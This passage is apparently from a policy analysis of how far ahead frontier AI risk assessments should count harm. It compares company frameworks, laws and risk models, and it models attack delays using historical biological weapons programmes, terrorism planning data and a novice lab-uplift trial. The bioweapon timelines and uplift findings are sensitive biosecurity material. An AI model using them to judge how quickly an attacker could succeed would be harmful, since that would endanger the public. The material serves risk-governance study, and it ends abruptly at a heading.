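But individual companies also release models every few months. Epoch AI's data include six versions of Anthropic's Opus model released between 22 May 2025 and 28 May 2026, 42 to 111 days apart. OpenAI released GPT-5, three other general versions and then GPT-5.5 in less than nine months, 28 to 98 days apart.

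A company that assessed risk only at an annual board meeting would release several models between assessments. Koessler and colleagues expect much of the risk from frontier AI to come from a few decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. Companies make these decisions whenever a model is ready, so they need a risk estimate then.

Frequent model releases do not necessarily call for a time window much shorter than a year. A model can stay in use long after a better one comes out, and the pace of releases does not determine how long an attacker needs to build a weapon.

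Competition from freely available models provides a better argument for a shorter period. Since January 2026, Epoch AI finds, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. If attackers can get equally good help elsewhere four months after a closed model's release, the closed model adds little risk from projects that start later. (The four months refer to general capability, and the gap may be different for a dangerous skill such as virology.)

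The short lag would be a reason to concentrate on misuse that begins in the first four months, but not to stop counting harm after four months, or after 12, because a project that begins in the second month may not kill anyone until the third year. The lag also makes withdrawal a weaker remedy. If a company withdraws a model after a year, attackers may already be able to download one just as capable.

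A year may still be a useful activity period for a whole company. Solvency II capital must cover an insurer's existing business and the new business it expects to write over the next 12 months. An AI company could set one annual limit for the models it already offers and those it plans to release. Suppose the limit is one expected death and the existing models account for 0.6. That leaves 0.4 for the year's new models, and if the first two use 0.3, the board must find further safeguards or delay the others. This would fit the budget cycle, since directors already know how to divide a fixed sum among competing projects.

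The company would have to estimate the risk of models that don't exist yet, which is difficult. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about 8 points. A board planning in January would therefore have to allow for a larger improvement by December than the one between those two models. The company would be wise to keep part of the limit in reserve and revise the plan before each release.

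### How often to review, and how far ahead to count

A company must choose how often to review a risk and how far ahead each review counts harm, and the two periods can differ. Most banks in the Basle survey looked one year ahead, but they revisited their capital allocation at intervals ranging from a month to a year. European insurers must recalculate their required capital at least once a year, and sooner if their risks change significantly, although some of the claims they count may take decades to arrive.

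The business cycle is a good reason to review AI risk at least once a year, with extra reviews before important releases. Company policies and laws can set other intervals. But an annual schedule doesn't require a one-year window, since each review could count harm over five years.

The period over which a company counts harm needs to be at least as long as the time between its risk reviews. If a company reviews its risk once a year but counts harm only six months ahead, no review covers the second half of the year. The counting period can be longer than the time between reviews, and reviewing more often does not make up for a short one. Twelve monthly reviews that each look one month ahead would cover all of 2027 but never include an attack in 2029.

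In the earlier example, a model deployed throughout 2027 has 0.4 expected deaths that year and 3 in 2029. If the company counts harm over five years, the board sees both figures before deployment and can demand stronger safeguards. A year later, no one has died, and suppliers of laboratory equipment have begun to check their customers more carefully. The company lowers its estimate for 2029 from 3 deaths to 1.5.

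The board can now ask the responsible executive to explain the change, without waiting until 2029 to see whether an attack happens. It should also ask someone independent to confirm that the suppliers' checks work, because the executive could have reached the lower number just by being optimistic.

A company might still limit the window to 12 months because it does not trust its forecasts beyond that. This limit on its forecasting ability would be just as serious if the company budgeted every two years.

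## What time windows do AI companies, laws and risk models use now?

The 12-month window that Koessler and colleagues suggested in 2024 has not come into wide use. Company policies, laws and risk models often mention a year, but usually to set how often a company must review something or to give the number of attacks per year. None of the main ones specifies how long after an AI model's deployment its harms still count.

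### Company thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from policies dated April 2025 to April 2026. The biological and cyber thresholds it quotes have no time window.

Anthropic's policy of April 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons. The upper one concerns expert-backed teams and damage far beyond that of COVID-19. That comparison fits badly with a short window, because COVID-19 killed people over several years and most reported deaths came after 2020. The policy gives no time period for these thresholds, and other details are missing too, since Anthropic has admitted that it is hard to be confident whether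 a model passes the lower biological threshold. Anthropic has had no cyber threshold since it dropped the category in February 2026.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. That date sets the baseline for marginal risk but doesn't limit when the harm must occur. OpenAI's definition of severe harm also has no time limit. It covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

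Google DeepMind has the greatest need for a time window. Under its September 2025 policy, a model reaches the cyber threshold if its help with high-impact attacks leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and the biological threshold has similar wording. Expected harm is a total over some period, so a model that adds $1 billion of expected damage a year adds $10 billion over a decade. The policy does not specify which figure to compare with "severe scale".

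The April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also sets thresholds without a time window. A model reaches the high threshold if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario that leads to a catastrophic outcome, such as the spread of known biological weapons to unskilled attackers. Meta defines catastrophic outcomes as ones that could plausibly result from access to frontier AI "in the future". Read literally, this definition would include an attack ten years after release.

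Meta includes only outcomes that are "instantaneous or irremediable", which means that once the outcome occurs, people either feel its effects immediately or have no feasible way to prevent them. OpenAI uses the same criterion. It concerns what happens after an attack and doesn't limit how long the attack takes to prepare. If a group takes three years to build a weapon and its victims die within days of its use, the outcome still qualifies. Harms that unfold gradually may not qualify, and Meta deals with those through other safety processes.

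The criterion doesn't remove the need for a time window. One of Meta's catastrophic outcomes is "significant financial loss" from automated scams, including ones in which criminals spend a long time winning a victim's trust. Each victim may feel the loss at once, but the total depends on the period over which losses are counted.

For loss of control, where people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down, Meta defines the outcome as the failure of a control, such as the ability to monitor a model in operation, and assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually result. It does this because it thinks nobody may be able to foresee when that harm would follow. This is like setting a threshold on the acquisition of a weapon instead of on deaths. Meta still has to estimate whether the control will fail, but not how long afterward the harm would occur.

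### Thresholds for the speed of AI progress

Some company thresholds include time periods, but these apply to the automation of AI research, in which models speed up the development of their successors. OpenAI's threshold requires a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's requires the rate of progress to double, which the company explains as two years of normal progress in one year. Google DeepMind's refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

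Meta looks at how quickly models saturate new benchmarks, meaning they score so highly that the test is no longer informative. It would treat progress as substantially faster if, within an 18-month period, models saturated at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields within six months of the benchmarks' release.

Anterola and colleagues show that the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds can require the same amount of extra progress. They take "several months" to mean three, and assume that Anthropic's doubling must last a year. Three months at five times the normal rate yields 15 months' worth of progress, and 12 months at twice the normal rate yields 24 months' worth. Both are 12 months' worth more than normal. They propose a common threshold of five times the normal rate for at least three months.

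(Anthropic's phrase "in one year" may only express a rate, as "kilometres per hour" does. In that case its threshold has no minimum duration and the equivalence fails.)

They apply their proposal to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2026. The previous model, 61 days older than Mythos, had scored 152, and the one before that, 134 days older than Mythos, had scored 145. Earlier Anthropic models had improved by about 16.4 points a year. Progress was 3.3 times that rate over the 61 days and 2.7 times over the 134 days. The proposed threshold requires the longer interval, because the shorter one is under three months. Both results are well below five times the normal rate, but in a closer case the choice of interval could determine whether a model crosses the threshold.

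These periods measure how fast models improve. A company could cross a threshold based on them without anyone being harmed, and the threshold would not determine whether an attack three years later counts.

### The EU code and American state laws

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. To set criteria for accepting risk, signatories define risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and decide which safeguards would make the risk at each tier acceptable. They also estimate the probability and severity of harm, for example as a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. The code does not require a time period in either the criteria or the estimates, so a company could report a 1–5% chance of €1–10 billion in damage without stating over how many years.

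The code asks signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. These are forecasts of capability, so a company could correctly predict that it will reach the next tier in 2027 without considering when somebody might use that model in an attack.

Signatories of the code must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and must normally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The yearly assessment covers how signatories expect to develop and offer their models over the next 12 months, and how they expect people to use them. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but its framework has a very similar clause. Meta reviews the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer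 adequate, and considers practices "currently and for the next 12 months".

These clauses are the closest thing to a 12-month window in current AI policy. But the year they describe is an activity period, covering development and use, and they set no follow-up period.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The law has no fixed cut-off date, though very distant harm may not count as foreseeable. According to Anterola and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figures.

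The single-incident rule limits which harms a company may add together. Suppose a group uses a model to kill 30 people in January and another 30 in June. If these are separate incidents, neither meets the threshold, although 60 people have died within six months. If the group releases a pathogen once and it kills 60 people over three years, the incident should qualify. Whether deaths can be added together therefore depends partly on when an incident ends, which the definition does not specify.

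The figures in SB 53 are also not a complete risk threshold, because they set a severity but no acceptable probability. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the state can penalise a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for exceeding a limit common to all companies.

The deadlines in these laws are for reviews and reports. Under California's SB 53, large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will also require a yearly review and will allow 72 hours for reporting incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are large enough to fall under SB 53, so each must review its framework yearly whatever its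 own policy requires.

### Risk models that count by the year

Researchers who want numerical limits on risk nearly always state them per year. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends expressing a company's risk tolerance as "probability times severity per unit of time", such as less than an X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year. Where severity is hard to quantify, it recommends limiting the yearly probability of a described event, for example to a 10% chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

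Even this doesn't specify a follow-up period, so an attack in 2029 that relied on a model's help in 2027 could count towards either year. Campos and colleagues want risk to stay below the tolerance "at all times". If the attack counts towards 2029, a company might break its limit that year because of help its model gave two years earlier.

They also show how easy it is to mix up units. They convert aviation's rate of one in a billion per flight-hour into one catastrophe per 114,155 plane-years by dividing a billion by the 8,760 hours in a year. That is correct only for an aircraft that flies every hour of the year. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, the same rate is one catastrophe in about 333,000 years of service.

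Murray and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for quantitative AI risk modeling*, break risk into the number of attacks per year, the probability that each succeeds and the harm if it does. Anterola and colleagues build their cyber model on this method. For each type of attack, expected harm is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability of success and h is the average harm from a successful attack. The harm that AI adds is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, summed over all types of attack.

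Because h has no stated time limit, it could include costs that a victim is still paying years later. The model is less clear about when to count an attempt. Suppose AI leads to ten extra attempts a year from 2027 onwards, and each takes three years. If N is the number of attempts that begin in a year, the model shows an increase in 2027. If N is the number that reach their target, it shows none until 2030. Phishing and most ransomware attacks are quick, so the two counts will be almost the same. The ambiguity matters more for biological weapons, to which the paper applies the same formula without giving values for N or h.

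### A yearly total beside a single incident

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack, then estimate how many attacks a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public service.

For ransomware against large companies, for example, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. AI adds 10% more attempts, of which 60% succeed, at a cost of $4 million each:

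0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The ten types together come to $67.9 billion a year. To bring this down to the $1 billion threshold in SB 53, the paper calculates that safeguards would need to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service gives them (1 ÷ 67.9 ≈ 0.0147).

The $67.9 billion is a total for all attacks in a year, while the $1 billion is for one incident. The researchers acknowledge this difference and say they use $1 billion only as an order-of-magnitude reference. They also say that most of their total comes from many small crimes, none of which would come close to meeting the legal definition. At the $10,000 they assume for a stolen account, it would take 100,000 successful attacks to reach $1 billion.

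Only two of the ten attack types in the model's inputs have an average loss above $1 billion: disruption of critical infrastructure ($3 billion) and attacks that compromise a whole country's systems ($10 billion). In the model, AI adds very little to either. Multiplying out the figures gives about 0.0026 extra successful attacks of these two types per year, or one in roughly 380 years. These extra attacks account for about $10 million of the $67.9 billion.

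That result is rough, because some attacks in the other categories would cost far more than the average. Attacks through a software supplier, for instance, average $500 million in the model, so a few would probably exceed $1 billion. The researchers describe their inputs as illustrative guesses, chosen so that the ten types add up to $500 billion. Still, the calculation shows that a yearly total of $67.9 billion is compatible with very few incidents of the size SB 53 describes.

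The opposite error is also possible. A model that creates a 1% yearly chance of a $50 billion attack adds $0.5 billion a year in expected harm. That is below the $1 billion reference, although the attack would cause 50 times the damage set as the legal threshold for catastrophe.

The comparison also depends on an arbitrary choice of period, because a limit on one incident doesn't specify one. If the researchers had added up harm over a month, the total would have been $5.7 billion, and safeguards would have needed to reduce access only to about 18%. Over ten years, at a constant rate, the total would have been $679 billion and the target about 0.15%.

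This could reverse their verdict on a release. They estimate that offering the model only to vetted customers would add $0.32 billion of harm a year, which is below the reference, but the total would pass $1 billion after a little over three years. They already treat this verdict as tentative because they had no measurements of how well vetting works. However, their proposed cyber threshold applies once a model can complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, regardless of the dollar figures.

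A regulator could avoid the mismatch by limiting the yearly probability of an incident costing more than $1 billion, which would address catastrophes, or by setting a separate limit on total losses per year, which would address the accumulated cost of ordinary crime.

### What the experts were asked

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in late 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. None of the statements concerned the period over which to count harm, so the results don't show how long experts think the window should be. The statement that introduced risk thresholds described them as limits on the likelihood and magnitude of harm, without mentioning time.

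The omission is a little surprising because Schuett also co-wrote the paper that suggested 12 months, and participants in a parallel public consultation recommended that paper most often. The omission may reflect how early the debate was. About a third of the experts neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative, and a time window matters most for a numerical limit.

Schuett and colleagues asked experts when to check whether a system exceeds a threshold. The options included before deployment, after deployment and at regular intervals of unspecified length. The experts strongly agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof", which the survey defined as updating them periodically as the technology develops. This supports regular reviews, but not any particular time window.

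The table compares the periods in each source. For the companies, it covers the thresholds for biological and cyber harm.

| Source | Activity period | Follow-up period | Review interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (April 2026) | Unstated | Unstated | At least yearly, under SB 53 |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Unstated | Unstated | At least yearly, under SB 53 |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Unstated | Unstated | At least yearly, under SB 53 |
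| Meta (April 2026) | Unstated in thresholds; reviews consider the next 12 months | Unstated; outcomes "in the future" | At least every 12 months |
| EU Code of Practice | Unstated in risk criteria; reviews consider the next 12 months | Unstated | At least every 12 months; normally six for reports on the most capable models |
| SB 53 | Unstated; counts a single incident | Unstated | At least yearly |
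| RAISE Act | Unstated; counts a single incident | Unstated | At least yearly |
| Campos and colleagues | One year, in their examples | Unstated | Limit applies "at all times" |
| Anterola and colleagues, cyber model | One year of attacks | Unstated | Unstated |
| Schuett and colleagues | Not asked | Not asked | Asked about "regular intervals", without a length |

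## How long does it take to develop and use a biological weapon?

The missing follow-up period matters only if AI-assisted projects take a long time to cause harm. Koessler and colleagues gave the example of biological weapons, which they said may take several years to develop. There are few historical cases, and their start dates are often the least certain detail. They support an estimate of several years for states and for groups that begin without expertise. But at least one group made people ill within months of starting, and an expert who already had access to a dangerous agent may have needed only weeks.

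### Five historical cases

The table gives the delay, counted from the decision to start until the first attempted use or, for states, until the weapons were ready.

| Case | Start | First attempted use, or weapons ready | Delay | Quality of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan | After an election defeat in February 1990 | Failed releases in early 1990 and again in 1993 | Months to the first attempt; no known deaths after three years | Members' recollections, many years later |
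| Rajneeshees, United States | Probably 1984 | August and September 1984 | Probably months | Good for the attack, from a criminal investigation; weaker for the start |
| Anthrax letters, United States | Unknown | 18 September 2001 | Possibly weeks | Exact for the letters; start inferred, and no trial |
| Iraq | 1985, after an effort abandoned in 1978 | Ready in December 1990; never used | More than five years | UN inspections, after years of Iraqi concealment |
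| Soviet Union | About 1928 | No confirmed use before the official end in 1992 | Unknown | Defectors and incomplete archives |

Aum Shinrikyo, a religious sect, ran the most extensive biological weapons programme by a non-state group yet discovered. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, its leader ordered the work after the sect's humiliating election result, and members attempted their first releases within months. Nobody appears to have fallen ill. The sect dismantled its facilities that autumn because it expected a police raid, restarted the programme in 1992, and failed again in 1993.

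The speed of the sect's first attempt is a poor guide to how long an effective attack takes to prepare, because the sect went ahead even though tests on animals had shown no effect. A more careful group would probably have taken longer to make its first attempt and had a better chance of killing someone.

Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* dates three indiscriminate attacks that Aum made with the nerve agent sarin. The first failed in March 1994, the second killed seven people in the town of Matsumoto that June, and the third killed 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The sect's first mass killing therefore came more than four years after its first order for a biological weapon, and only after it had switched to a chemical one. The biological project itself killed no one, so an assessor who followed only that project would have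 missed the sarin deaths.

Much of this chronology depends on memory. The Japanese authorities concentrated on the chemical programme, and Bleek reports that nobody seems to have questioned key members in detail about the biological one until an American research project did so. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) published the results in *Aum Shinrikyo*. The project, which Bleek worked on in its early stages, conducted its interviews well over a decade after the events.

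The Rajneeshees, an Indian guru's followers who had built a commune in Oregon, wanted to keep local people from voting in a November 1984 county election. They contaminated food in restaurants that September as a trial run. At least 751 people fell ill and none died. Former members' accounts suggest the group planned the attack earlier the same year, so the whole project would fit within a 12-month window.

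Proof that it was an attack would not have come within the 12-month window. Health officials first blamed restaurant workers' hygiene, and the truth came out about a year later, when the guru publicly accused his own aides. A company that checked its risk estimate against known attacks after 12 months could have mistaken an attack like this for an ordinary outbreak.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that an army scientist had sent them alone, but he died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence by itself could not establish where the material came from. Investigators pointed to his unusual late-night work in his laboratory in the weeks before the mailings. If the FBI was right, he could prepare the attack quickly because he already had many years of experience with the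 bacterium and access to it through his job.

Iraq restarted its biological weapons programme in 1985 and, even with a government's money and protection, took more than five years to prepare weapons for use. They were ready shortly before the Gulf War, but Iraq didn't use them. The Soviet programme lasted more than 60 years without any confirmed use in war, although some former insiders have alleged that one occurred. The time a state needs to make a weapon is a poor guide to when it will use it, since it may keep the weapon as a deterrent or never find a reason to use it.

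Accidents in a weapons programme can also cause deaths. In 1979, a leak from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, about half a century after the programme began. A risk model that counts deaths only from the time someone decides to attack would exclude them.

We know about all five cases because somebody attacked, confessed, defected or let inspectors in. The cases don't include projects that people quietly abandoned or any that are still under way. If someone began a three-year project in 2025 with help from an AI model, there might be nothing to observe yet.

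### How long terrorists usually plan

Data on ordinary terrorism are much better. *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors*, by Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, used American federal court cases to reconstruct how terrorists prepared between 1980 and 2016. The researchers could date both the preparations and the actual or planned attack for 272 incidents.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) applies these data to the misuse of AI but misreads two figures. The middle half of planning times ran from about 20 to 285 days, not 20 to about 95 days as the paper reports. The quarters are 0–20 days, 21–95 days, 96–285 days, and 286 days or more. The paper also reports that 98% of cases concluded within three years, but that figure refers to individual acts of preparation, such as buying materials or watching a target, rather than whole plots.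 The longest planning time was 2,438 days, or nearly seven years.

The correction triples the upper end of the range, but most plots still took less than a year. About 24% took 286 days or more, so the share that took over a year can't be higher.

Smith and colleagues also divide attacks by the sophistication of the weapon. Of the attacks using the most sophisticated weapons, 41% took at least 286 days to plan, compared with 9% of those using the least sophisticated. The 41% is not an estimate for biological attacks, because the top class also includes aircraft and "projectile weapons" such as guns, which attackers can buy without learning to make them.

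These data are a weak guide to biological weapons for other reasons too. A group that plants a bomb usually knows in advance that bombs work, whereas Aum spent years on weapons that didn't. An earlier analysis of the same database by START (2016), a terrorism research consortium, counted time from the first confirmed act of preparation for a particular plot. If a student spent four years learning microbiology and then decided to attack, those four years would not be counted. And because the database covers federal prosecutions, we can learn little from it about plots that nobody discovered.

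The timing of individual acts may be more useful for setting AI risk thresholds than total planning times, since a company needs to know how long after its model's help the harm will come. Of the acts of acquiring expertise, 24% took place more than a year before the attack, compared with 14% for acquiring materials and 12% for surveillance. A chatbot that teaches someone a skill is probably helping at an early stage. So even for mostly conventional attacks, a 12-month window would miss more of the harm from teaching than from help with scouting a target.

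Long projects give the police more time to stop them, but beyond the first three weeks, extra planning time made almost no difference to how often plots failed. Smith and colleagues find that 24% of plots planned within 20 days failed, compared with 51% of those that took 21 to 95 days and 53% of those that took at least 286 days. These figures give a company little reason to discount an attack just because it would take a long time to prepare.

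Zhang treats the data only as a proxy and warns that they weren't designed to measure AI misuse. His scale for describing attackers puts everyone who needs six months or more in the same category. We therefore can't use it to tell whether an attack falls inside a 12-month window, since a seven-month project and a five-year project get the same label, though it may be precise enough for designing a test of a model.

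### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best experimental evidence on whether AI speeds up this kind of work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, switched off.

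For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructor or written protocol, but they could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

The main test was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

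After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a modest hindrance or a substantial help. People with AI also got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

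Participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, but the researchers found no significant difference in time on the other tasks, or on the three central tasks together. They counted anyone who never succeeded as having taken the whole period, so the six-day difference is partly due to more people succeeding with AI (69% against 55%), not only to people working faster.

Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed before the results came out expected more participants to succeed, predicting that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. One of the trial's co-authors explains these high expectations in a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. By early 2025, an OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but learning to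 do the work evidently takes longer than answering questions about it.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, makes a similar distinction. Employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a short series of procedures. The researchers count help from AI as real only if it raises someone's practical skill until they can do the task competently. Developing that skill takes practice, and better advice does not make cells grow faster.

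### What eight weeks can show about several years

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total, which is about a month of full-time work. Nine completed the central tasks in that time, five of them without AI. This is a reason to doubt that a determined novice would need several years to do the laboratory work.

But the researchers had removed many causes of delay. They supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work, and let people do the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Nobody had to hide, find money or recover from a police raid. However, the researchers also added a cause of delay by not letting participants study outside the sessions, which a real attacker would do.

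The other 144 people did not finish, so the trial can't show how much longer they would have needed or whether they would ever have succeeded. The trial also tested only one kind of obstacle. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) identifies three that currently hold back lone attackers: finding a suitable virus, acquiring the laboratory skills, and planning an attack without being caught. Its risk model has six inputs, including how many people could make a virus and how many would try in a given year, but none for how long an attempt takes.

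A simple formula shows why faster laboratory work may not bring a project within the window. Suppose a project takes T months without AI, and AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k. The new duration is

T × (1 − s + s/k)

If a project takes 36 months and a third of that is laboratory learning, doubling the speed of learning cuts the total to 30 months. Even if learning took no time, the project would still take 24 months. AI would have to shorten most of the stages to bring the total under 12 months.

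AI could even increase the average time that successful projects take. Suppose that without AI, only skilled groups succeed, and they take one year. With AI, some novices who would otherwise have given up also succeed, but they take three years. The average rises although no group has become slower. An estimate of how much AI speeds up existing projects would miss the novices' attacks.

### Newer models and more skilled users

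The models used in the trial are now old. Participants received two new models during the trial, but even the newest was about six months old when the results came out in February 2026. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using models released in 2026.

Such a gap is normal. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial in medical AI tested a model released 21 months before the trial was published. The leading model has recently changed about every seven weeks, so an eight-week trial can be out of date before it ends. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for the most advanced models.

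AI may speed up experts more than novices. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents, which can carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, let experts test many more designs than before. A sophisticated actor might develop dangerous designs substantially faster as a result. For now this applies mainly to computer work, but the analysis suggests that laboratory work may also become possible to automate. That could remove some delays that better advice cannot.

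In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. They presumably expect other obstacles to an attack to remain, and overcoming those would also take time.

### After the release

The delay before a release is separate from the period over which people die afterwards. An agent that doesn't spread between people usually kills quickly. For example, the last victim of the anthrax letters died on 21 November 2001, 64 days after the sender posted the first letters.

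An epidemic can kill people for years. Countries have reported more than seven million deaths from COVID-19, but only about 40,000 of them had occurred by the end of March 2020, about four months after the first known cases. If an attacker released a similar disease eight months after a model's deployment, a 12-month window would include the attack but less than 1% of the reported deaths.

Some epidemics are faster. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed most of its victims within a few months that autumn. A risk model therefore needs separate estimates of the time until release and the course of the disease. The course of the disease depends much more on the pathogen, vaccines and public health measures than on how the attacker learned to make the weapon.

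### Delays by type of actor

These cases vary too much for a single figure. The ranges below are rough judgements, most of them based on one or two examples, and they cover only the time until the weapon is first used or finished.

| Type of actor | Plausible delay | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with existing access to an agent | Weeks to months | Anthrax letters |
| Organised group seeking to make people ill | Months | Rajneeshees |
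| Well-funded group without the right expertise, seeking mass deaths | Months to a first attempt; several years to a success, if it comes at all | Aum Shinrikyo |
| State starting a programme | Five years or more to usable weapons | Iraq |
| Novice with help from current AI | Unknown; some laboratory skills within months | Hong and colleagues |

It is therefore reasonable to claim that development may take several years, though it won't always. How well a 12-month window works depends on whom the model helps. The expert in the first row could act within the window but also needs the least help. The lower biological thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI concern people with basic training or none, who have the most to learn before they can carry out an attack, so a 12-month window is likely to work worst for them.

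## How much harm does a 12-month window leave out?

When a project takes several years, most or all of its harm falls outside a 12-month window. The share left out depends on when people start their projects and how much the delays vary. A simple model, using invented numbers that don't describe any real AI system, shows how large the effect can be.

### A model of the delay

Suppose that people start harmful projects at an even rate throughout the first year after a model's release. Each project that succeeds causes its harm after a delay of D years. Let F(x) be the probability that D is at most x years. A project that starts s years after the release has 1 − s years left before the window closes, so the probability that its harm falls inside is F(1 − s). Averaging over all starting times gives the share of the harm that the window includes:

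Share = ∫₀¹ F(x) dx

Projects that start during a 12-month window have, on average, only six months to cause harm that counts. A project that starts in the first week has almost a year, but one that starts in the last week has only a few days. The window would include half of the harm if every project took exactly six months to cause it, and none if every project took a year or more.

Delays usually vary, so some harm may fall inside even when the average is long. One common assumption is an exponential delay, in which a project is equally likely to finish in the coming month however long it has already lasted. With an average of three years, the share is

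1 − 3 × (1 − e^(−1/3)) ≈ 15%

An exponential delay averaging three years probably overstates how often a biological weapon project succeeds quickly, because 28% of successful projects would finish within a year of starting. A more realistic project might have three stages, such as learning the skills, obtaining the materials and producing the weapon. If the stages happen in sequence and each has an exponential delay averaging one year, the total still averages three years. But only about 8% of successful projects would then finish within a year of starting, because all three stages have to go quickly. If projects start at an even rate through the 12-month window, about 2.3% of the successful ones finish before it closes.

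The table shows how much of the harm from first-year projects an assessor would include by counting for longer.

| Delay, averaging three years | To end of year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exactly three years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Exponential | 15% | 39% | 56% | 78% | 96% |
| Three stages of one year each, on average | 2.3% | 19% | 45% | 82% | Over 99% |

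The three-stage case overtakes the exponential one by the end of year five because it has fewer very slow projects as well as fewer very quick ones.

The assumption that starting times are spread evenly matters less than the shape of the delay. The window would include the largest possible share of the harm if everyone started on the day of release, and that share would be 28% in the exponential case and 8% in the three-stage case.

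More stages make the share smaller still. To estimate the chance that a biological attack succeeds, Anterola and colleagues divide it into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. They don't estimate how long each stage lasts. If six stages followed one another and took six months each on average, the total would again average three years, but the window would include only 0.3% of the harm. (Real stages overlap, and an attacker has to evade detection throughout, so this is probably an extreme case.)

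The average delay can also mislead when very different people misuse the same model. Suppose half of the harm comes from experts who take three months and half from novices who take five years and nine months. The average is again three years, but the window includes 38% of the harm, made up of nearly all the harm from what experts do in the first nine months and none from the novices. The calculation must also weight each project by its harm. If quick attacks are common but kill few people, the window may include most attacks and still leave out most deaths.

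A 12-month window leaves out much less of the harm from cyberattacks. Zhang cites data from the security company Mandiant on dwell time, the number of days an attacker is inside a computer system before someone detects the intrusion. The median in 2025 was 14 days, although about 6% of intrusions went undetected for more than a year. If the harm came at the end of the dwell time, a 12-month window would include roughly 70% to 90% of it, depending on where the cases fall within Mandiant's broad bands. Dwell time is only a rough substitute for the delay before harm, because it leaves out any preparation before the break-in and an attacker may do the damage long before anyone notices.

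### Two risks under one limit

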